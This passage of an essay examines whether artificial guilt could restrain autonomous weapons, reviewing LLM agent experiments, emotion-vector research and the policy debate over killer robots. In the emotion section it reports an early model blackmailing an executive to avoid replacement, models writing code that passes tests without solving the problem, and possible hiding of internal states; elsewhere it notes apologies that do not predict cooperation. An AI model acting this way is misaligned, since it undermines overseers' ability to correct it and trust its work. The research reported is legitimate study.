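The guilt system responds only after an agent has tapped the grid, so it does nothing to prevent the first violation. Qwen's best result under scarcity was an average of 3.9 violations per game with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is possible only if nine games had four violations and one had three. Each game had four agents, so the simplest explanation is that nearly every agent tapped the grid once and then stopped.

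That is a great improvement on 31 violations. But a single tap raises an agent's total supply from 10 units to 20, more than it needs for the whole game, so an agent that felt guilty after its first violation could stop without running short. The system stopped pointless hoarding, but the experiment didn't test whether guilt would restrain an agent that still had something important to gain by doing harm, as a drone with a valuable target in view would.

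The choice of model mattered more than the guilt system. Without a guilt system, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged less than one violation per game at every level of supply, but only 45% of its agents survived under scarcity. They could all have survived by sharing the battery properly, so they lacked coordination, which guilt would not obviously have given them.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested the guilt system on only two models, chosen because they were among the worst behaved. Both are old by late 2026, and a newer model might need the system less or respond to it differently. The researchers also defined the one violation in advance, and the program always registered it correctly. An armed robot would first have to detect the harm and recognise itself as the cause.

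An agent that should not commit even one violation needs a check before it acts. Researchers were testing such checks in text games before Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built 25 text-based adventure games and labelled every possible state of each game, so that they could score an agent's conduct in thousands of morally significant situations. They used models with some commonsense moral knowledge to assess the agents' actions and steer them away from harm. They called this an "elementary artificial conscience" and found that it improved the agents' behaviour without making them worse at the games.

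This conscience resembles Arkin's governor, but it relies on moral judgments a model has learned instead of rules a programmer has written. It doesn't involve guilt. The finding that behaving ethically did not reduce performance is welcome, but it may not carry over to war, where holding fire can mean losing the target. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures the trade-off between rewards and ethical behaviour. Mohammadi and Yavari point out that the violations it covers are more complex and social than the single forbidden act in their own game.

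### Apologies and the next move

Several agents in the power-grid game apologised, but language models apologise easily. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested whether such apologies predict what a model does next.

The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and gave a reason. After seeing the other's answer, it chose its next move. The researchers ran 8,640 games, divided among Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

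After defecting, Claude cooperated in about 73% of the following rounds if it had apologised and in 41% if it had not, so its apologies helped predict its behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of rounds, respectively. Their partners were less forgiving and cooperated in only 66% and 46%.

Mistral's apologies were a much less reliable sign that it would cooperate. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. It also apologised when its partner had betrayed it. In the version without information about earlier rounds, all 30 such games ended with both players defecting just after apologising.

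The models' explanations were no more reliable than their apologies. When a model had defected and its stated reason for apologising was to repair trust, the next round ended in mutual cooperation about 74% of the time for Claude but only 23% for Mistral.

In another part of the experiment, the models could offer compensation by taking on some of their partner's penalty points. After one-sided defections, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not from Claude and Mistral. However, the compensation was only nominal, because the adjusted penalties did not affect any later score.

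These are associations, and the apology itself may have changed nothing, since a model that was already going to cooperate may have been more likely to apologise. The models had also not betrayed anyone, because the researchers had supplied the previous result. Still, the Mistral figures show that nobody should accept a machine's apology as evidence of functional guilt, which requires a change in what the machine does. To find out whether a robot had learned from an attack on an occupied house, an inspector would have to give it another occupied house in a simulator and see what it did.

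### Guilt inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity as well as in its words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then fed the stories back to it and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some further cleaning, they called the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

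"Guilty" was one of the 171 words. Its vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The vector was also activated by a test prompt that never used the word "guilty", in which a user had forgotten their mother's birthday and the mother had found out that they were at a party instead. Claude therefore has an internal representation of guilt that can be activated without the word itself.

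This test concerned the user's guilt, so it doesn't show that the model represents its own wrongdoing in the same way. The vector's top words also include "shame", which matters because people who feel ashamed are more likely to hide what they did.

To find out whether emotion vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model works. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of these tests. The released version rarely does. Steering towards desperation increased blackmail, and steering towards calm reduced it.

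On programming tasks with impossible requirements, desperation also made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and calm made it less likely.

The summary also gives results for anger and nervousness but none for guilt. The research is therefore good evidence that emotion-like states can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show what guilt in particular would do.

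Guessing the effect of guilt from the effects of other emotions would be risky. Weakening nervousness increased blackmail, which suggests that an unpleasant state can restrain a model. But desperation is also unpleasant, and strengthening it increased blackmail. Moderate anger increased blackmail too, while strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A guilty model might confess and repair the damage, or it might delete the logs to hide the mistake. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards guilt just after it has made a harmful mistake, then checking whether it reports the mistake.

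The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or writing at that moment. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that stored the assistant's mood, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. Guilt of this kind would therefore not build up like Arkin's running total. A robot using such a model would probably need a written record to stay cautious for a whole mission, as the agents with memory had in the power-grid game.

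The emotions also didn't always show in the model's words. Steering the model towards desperation sometimes made it cheat more while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the vectors for early signs of trouble, and warns that training a model to suppress emotional language might only teach it to hide its internal states. Such monitoring might also catch a model whose guilt vector rises while it tells its operator that everything went well.

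Changing one emotion can affect others. According to *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, weakening positive emotions makes a model less prone to flattery but also harsher. Strengthening guilt might similarly make a model so apologetic that it accepts blame for errors it didn't make, and its reports would then be useless to an investigator.

### When guilty agents survive

Guilt can put an agent at a disadvantage against rivals that feel none. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) calls guilt a puzzling emotion because it leads people to sacrifice their own interests to make amends, and even to punish themselves. One would expect evolution to remove such a trait.

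Researchers study guilt with simulated populations whose members play games and copy successful players. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains that such models cannot represent an emotion, so researchers study the behaviour that the emotion causes in people.

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c, and the partner gains a larger amount, b. A guilt-prone player who defects must punish itself by subtracting γ (gamma) from its own payoff. Some of these players then switch to cooperating, while others keep defecting and punishing themselves.

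Guilt-prone players also differ in whether they consider their partner's guilt. A player with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever it defects. A player with social guilt first checks whether its partner feels guilty too. If the partner doesn't, the player feels no guilt and doesn't change its behaviour. Checking also reduces the player's payoff by an amount written γₛ.

Suppose that two players meet for ten rounds, c is 1, b is 2, γ is 1 and checking is free. A player with non-social guilt meets a defector who never feels guilty:

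- In round one, both defect and gain nothing, and the guilty player pays 1 to punish itself.
- In the next nine rounds, the guilty player cooperates and loses 1 each time, while the defector gains 2 each time.
- The guilty player ends with −10 and the defector with 18.

Guilt that ignores others' feelings is therefore easy to exploit. A player with social guilt would have noticed that the defector felt no guilt, so it would have kept defecting and ended with zero. When two players with social guilt meet, both feel guilty after the first round and cooperate for the other nine. Each gains 9 × (2 − 1) = 9 and loses 1 to guilt, which leaves 8.

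The penalty for guilt, γ, has to fall within a certain range, and it must be at least as large as c, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. If γ is less than c, a player does better to keep defecting and accept the penalty every time. Agents that do wrong now and atone later are making the same calculation.

Guilt can also cost too much. For social guilt to have the advantage over unfeeling defectors in a game of Ω rounds, the costs must satisfy this condition:

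γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

In the example, this becomes γ + 11γₛ < 9. The cost of guilt, γ, must therefore be below 9 if the cost of checking, γₛ, is 0, and below 3.5 if γₛ is 0.5.

In a population where everyone meets everyone, non-social guilt died out. Social guilt survived if checking reduced payoffs only slightly, and it did best when γ was close to c. When γ is higher, players who always cooperate have an advantage over guilt-prone ones because they never lose payoff to guilt. But defectors can easily exploit them, so too much guilt in a population can end up helping defectors, who feel none.

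Non-social guilt did better when players met only their neighbours. The researchers tested this on a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, and on a network of 1,000 players where a few had many connections. Guilt-prone players formed clusters that protected them from defectors. In the network, non-social guilt became common when the benefit of cooperating was four times its cost.

In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, the published version of this work, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) suggest that such results can help engineers design cooperative systems. That is reasonable for software agents that trade or share resources with each other. An engineer could make an agent's guilt depend on its partners' conduct, so that dishonest agents could not exploit it.

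The same design would be dangerous in a weapon. A drone with social guilt would regret killing civilians only if the enemy regretted killing them too, and civilians aren't players in the game and can't protect themselves by cooperating. A weapon therefore needs non-social guilt, the kind most open to exploitation. This fits the concern that an enemy could disarm Arkin's helicopter by moving civilians towards its targets.

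Players in these models also defect only on purpose, whereas Arkin designed his guilt variable for unintended harm. The models help explain whether restraint can survive competition, but not whether guilt makes an agent's next forecast more accurate.

An earlier model by Pereira and colleagues let a guilty player apologise instead of punishing itself. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, the model treated an apology as an honest sign of commitment to future cooperation. Mistral's behaviour is a good reason not to assume that a language model's apology is also an honest sign of such commitment.

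### What guilt does in people

The evidence on people is much richer, and it mostly supports Arkin's choice of guilt as a model. The psychologist June Tangney and colleagues found that people who described situations that made them feel ashamed were more concerned with how others judged them, while those who described feeling guilty were more concerned with how they had affected others. They also reported that guilt-prone people are as likely to get angry as anyone else but tend to handle anger better, by talking without hostility and correcting the problem directly. Since the survey of troops in Iraq linked anger to mistreatment of civilians, guilt may help angry soldiers behave better, but this benefit would not apply to Arkin's robot, which has no anger.

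Experiments that induce guilt support its link with better behaviour. The psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au found that inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Other unpleasant feelings don't necessarily have this effect. *Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web* cites experiments in which guilt made people more helpful and fear did not.

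*Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study in 20 countries, also found that guilt led people to take more account of others, while shame about what others might think had little effect. But people often avoided guilt by deliberately ignoring the consequences of their decisions. This is a serious weakness, and Arkin's formula shares it because it adds no guilt for damage that nobody looks for.

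Guilt can also lead people to treat their victim generously while leaving others worse off, as de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011) found in a series of experiments reported in *What Is Moral About Guilt?* *What is moral about moral emotions* describes two of these experiments. In one, participants divided 50 euros among the birthday of someone they had wronged, a collection for flood victims, and themselves. Guilty participants gave more for the birthday and less to the flood victims than other participants did, and kept the same amount for themselves. The result was the same when another friend's birthday replaced the flood victims.

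Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior*, repeated the test with 30 Italian students. Each student played a game to win lottery tickets for a partner. The researchers told half of the students that they had played poorly and so had won nothing for their partner. The students then divided six tickets between themselves, the partner and a third person. Those who felt guilty gave more to the partner and less to the third person, without giving up any of their own share.

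In a second experiment, with 60 students, some read a note from the third person about a painful break-up and imagined how she felt. Guilty students in this group still gave extra tickets to the partner, but now took them from their own share. The result is tentative because the groups had only 15 students each, but it suggests that guilt works best in someone who also cares about people they haven't harmed.

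A robot designed to make amends could help those it has harmed at the expense of others. Suppose a drone protecting a column of refugees bombs the wrong house. If its guilt mechanism makes it stay and guide medics to the wounded, the family in the house benefits, but the refugees lose their protection. To decide well, the drone would have to weigh the needs of everyone affected, and a guilt variable records only the harm the drone has already done.

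Another problem is that a machine that learned from people's reactions to guilt could learn to hide its mistakes. *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* describes an experiment in which participants who heard that they had caused a shared task to fail gave their partners more money the guiltier they felt. When the partner was to blame, participants punished a partner who looked guilty more, especially if the two were close friends. The machine's trainers would therefore have to reward it for reporting its mistakes.

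## Whether the promise of a conscience eases the way for autonomous weapons

In 2008, while Arkin's Army project was still running, Sharkey wrote in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaigning group, that he feared military public relations would use the promise of an "artificial conscience" to "allay opposition to the premature use of autonomous weapons". He expected the military to argue that robots able to recognise lawful targets were coming soon, so armies should use the weapons now, whatever the civilian casualties.

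For the promise of a conscience to ease the way for autonomous weapons, military spokespeople would have to cite it as a reason to deploy the weapons early, and it would have to persuade people who would otherwise object. The public record supports a weaker claim. A roboticist and two law professors used the promise of more ethical robots to argue against a ban, but the Pentagon has mostly justified autonomous weapons on other grounds.

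### The lawyers who cited Arkin

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, called himself "genuinely agnostic" about whether robots would ever make better ethical decisions than soldiers in a 2009 Opinio Juris blog post, *"Guilty Robots" in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue*. He could imagine a time when overriding the robot would be presumed a war crime. He strongly favoured Arkin's research, partly because writing a program forces people to spell out moral judgments they would otherwise skip.

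Three years later, he and Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, wrote that leading roboticists were trying to turn distinction and proportionality into algorithms, and cited Arkin's work as one of the most ambitious attempts. Their case against a treaty had three main parts:

- Autonomy will arrive in small steps, so states will never agree on which weapons a treaty covers.
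- Countries that face a well-armed rival will not give up a useful weapon.
- Autonomous weapons might eventually harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, and a ban would rule that out.

Only the last part depends on research like Arkin's. Anderson and Waxman conceded that relying on the promise of artificial intelligence risks "pushing us down a slippery slope", because people may wait for technology to overcome human failings instead of dealing with those failings directly. Sharkey had a similar fear. Anderson and Waxman answered that stating the legal tests early would steer engineers towards weapons that could pass them. That might work for a government that takes the tests seriously, but they also expected that some country would build and sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby.

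The conscience looks less important in Anderson and Waxman's longer version of the argument, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They expected responsible states to give early weapons hard rules, such as holding fire if any person is within a set distance of the target. Such a rule needs something like Arkin's governor, but not a guilt variable. They thought states could field these weapons without first solving the difficult moral problems, because the weapons would do much less than the law allows.

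### Arkin's conditions

Arkin used his research to oppose a ban, but he did not ask armies to deploy anything soon. In 2013 he supported a UN investigator's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He wrote that his prototype was far from a "fieldable solution".

He gave more detail in his December 2015 reply to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM. He wanted the moratorium to last at least until states had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. If the weapons could not, he was "not averse to a ban". Even successful robots would work only on specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. They would fight alongside soldiers in wars between states, and a human could override them at any time.

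An army that kept to these demanding conditions could not deploy weapons as early as Sharkey feared. But Arkin's position is weakened by his own argument in 2013 that a ban seemed unenforceable, which he compared to Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. A moratorium would be just as hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to look for the same weapons.

The lawyers Anderson and Waxman cited Arkin to show that programmers were working on the law's requirements, and Arkin cited them for the view that existing law might protect civilians well enough. A legislator who read both could easily think the case for autonomous weapons was stronger than it was, because neither had evidence that a robot could meet those requirements in the field.

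### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board did almost the opposite of what Sharkey had predicted. In its July 2012 report, it urged the Defense Department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). The board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits. It wanted more of this automation without any artificial conscience, and it criticised the debate on robot ethics, citing Arkin's book, as a distraction from writing good rules of engagement.

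The board also complained that the debate made people distrust unmanned systems by suggesting that robots would act on their own initiative. If so, talk of a conscience makes autonomous weapons harder to accept. Sharkey quoted the board's warning about distraction in support of his call for a ban, although the board itself wanted more autonomy in military systems.

Neither Sharkey nor the board measured how people react to the word "guilt". In a survey experiment, researchers could describe the same armed robot to two groups of legislators or officers, calling the mechanism "guilt" for one group and a "weapons disabler" for the other, and ask whether they would deploy it. The result would give Sharkey's fear some support if the "guilt" group was more willing to deploy the robot, and would support the board if that group was less willing.

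In HuffPost's *The DoD's New Moral Code*, a critic of the report noted that the Pentagon did not appear to endorse "ethical governors". The writer was not reassured and accused the department of redefining autonomy to avoid questions of morality and responsibility. The criticism is a reminder that rejecting a machine conscience does not by itself make anyone more careful with machines.

### What the armed forces adopted

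The US Army paid for Arkin's prototype, but he did not know whether the military would ever use it when he spoke to Communications of the ACM. In 2017 he told Weng that the system "was not intended to be fielded" and that the project had ended around 2010, though he hoped others might use its core ideas. By then he was adapting the governor and adaptor for a robot that would step in when people with Parkinson's disease and their carers began to shout at each other.

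Automated weapons entered service without a guilt or reflection mechanism. Arkin's examples include the Patriot missile system and Phalanx, a ship's gun system that can find, track and fire at targets by itself. These systems are evidence against the idea that militaries need the promise of a conscience before they can deploy autonomous weapons, although shooting down missiles is much easier to justify than shooting at people.

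US policy makes officials responsible for the ethical check. The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the policy, explains that senior leaders must conduct two extra reviews of some kinds of autonomous weapon, one before the weapon enters the acquisition process and one before it is used in the field. They check that it works as it should and complies with US law.

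The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Arkin had called the 2012 version "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium", which overstated its restrictions. According to the former official, many people inside the Pentagon also wrongly believed that it prohibited such weapons.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) came closer to Arkin's subject in 2024, when it announced ASIMOV, a programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Such benchmarks would help officials judge a weapon before using it, but would not enable the weapon to judge itself.

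### Geneva, November 2026

The international debate also focuses more on what people must control than on what a machine might feel or simulate. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

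Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, because 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

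The arguments for a treaty resemble Sharkey's but leave out the artificial conscience. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office doubted that machines could make the complex assessments the law requires. A better guilt variable would not resolve the campaigners' concerns or the UN office's.

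The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict others. These rules would still allow ship defences against missiles, but they would ban the missions Arkin has in mind. A robot that clears rooms or hunts snipers targets people, so it would be illegal even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

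In Washington, the case for autonomous weapons is mainly about cost and numbers. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. In his memo, he argues that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles the military has long relied on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The next day, the Army's acting secretary ordered officials to prioritise fielding several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028.

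The command is still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a target date of 1 October 2027. The president can establish it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

None of the reported reasons for the command involves a machine conscience. Officials reassure the public by talking about human oversight. Under the 2023 directive, designers must let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump ordered an updated directive and told the military to speed up its use of AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

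Sharkey's worry about comforting language may apply more to "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to "artificial conscience". Many people would take "human judgment" to mean that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. An officer could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. That might be enough for a missile defence system at sea, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon used in a town.

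Not all makers of AI systems have encouraged deployment either. Anthropic tries to train Claude to behave well, and its constitution for the model covers how Claude should treat its own mistakes, but the company did not treat this training as a reason to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. AP reports that it sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in them. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

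### Banning the weapons or testing them

In 2008 Sharkey asked for international discussion and legislation on how, where and when armies could use autonomous robots. By 2012 he wanted a total global ban on developing weapons that select human targets by themselves. He argued that a technical fix that may never arrive should not influence the decision. He also thought waiting was dangerous, because a robot does not count as a weapon until someone arms it. The legal review of new weapons could therefore come too late, after an army had bought the robots and needed only to add missiles, as the United States did with the Predator drone in 2001.

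Sharkey took the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions as his model. The United States, Russia and China did not sign them, but he observed in 2012 that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since the treaties. That record looks worse now because Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022. A treaty can still reduce a weapon's use without stopping every army, but it is least likely to restrain countries that believe they are fighting for survival.

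The opposing policy would permit an autonomous weapon once it has proved good enough. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls parts of Arkin's architecture dated but defends his main point, that a weapon needs to perform better than the average human soldier, not perfectly. If such a weapon existed, banning it would lead to the deaths of civilians it would have spared. This is a serious moral objection to a ban, and opponents of the weapons should not dismiss it just because the weapon does not exist yet.

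The average soldier is too easy a standard, however. If an army would otherwise send a drone with a trained pilot, the robot should be compared with that drone. The drone's pilot is in no physical danger, so the robot loses much of the advantage that Arkin expects it to have from not needing to protect itself.

Neither a ban nor the moratorium Arkin proposed in 2015 would let an army use his robots now. The moratorium would halt development as well as deployment, but Arkin wanted research to continue, and the halt could end if that research showed that the weapons would spare civilians. Under a permanent ban on development, researchers would have little reason to gather evidence that might show the ban was a mistake.

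### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a fair comparison of how often autonomous and human-controlled weapons wrongly harm civilians on the same kind of mission. Suppose human-controlled strikes do so 2% of the time and autonomous strikes 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind. A government that required this evidence before deploying autonomous weapons would have to get it from a source other than their deployment.

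One way around the problem is to test the software without letting it fire. It could receive the same sensor data as human crews on real missions and record when it would have attacked. Independent investigators could then check whether it would have held fire when the crew killed civilians, and whether it would have attacked people whom the crew rightly spared. The method is limited because nobody can observe the outcome of an attack that did not happen. But if the software would often have attacked civilians whom the crews spared, that would be a strong reason not to arm it.

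Good results should shift Sharkey's view somewhat. He granted in 2012 that machines might within fifty years gain a limited ability to discriminate in narrow circumstances, and that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind about the technology. Repeated failures should also shift the view of Arkin, who has said he would accept a ban if the goal of reducing civilian deaths proved unattainable.

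Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on test results. Sharkey also objects that nobody could clearly be held accountable for a robot's mistakes. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but he still finds something ethically wrong with such targeting. Someone who agrees with him could support a ban even if the robot passed every test.

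Governments would also need to know whether armies keep to the narrow missions for which a weapon was approved. If an army receives approval for a robot that guards an empty border and sends it into a city two years later, the original test provides little evidence about the risk to civilians there. Inspectors could check this by comparing each weapon's approved uses with its actual missions, if armies released the records.

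The guilt variable needs a separate test, since a robot with both a governor and an adaptor might do well only because of the governor. Researchers would have to run the same robot with and without the adaptor, using realistic rates of forecasting error and late reports of deaths, and compare the number of civilians harmed. Unless the adaptor reduced that number, it would add nothing to the case for permitting the weapon.
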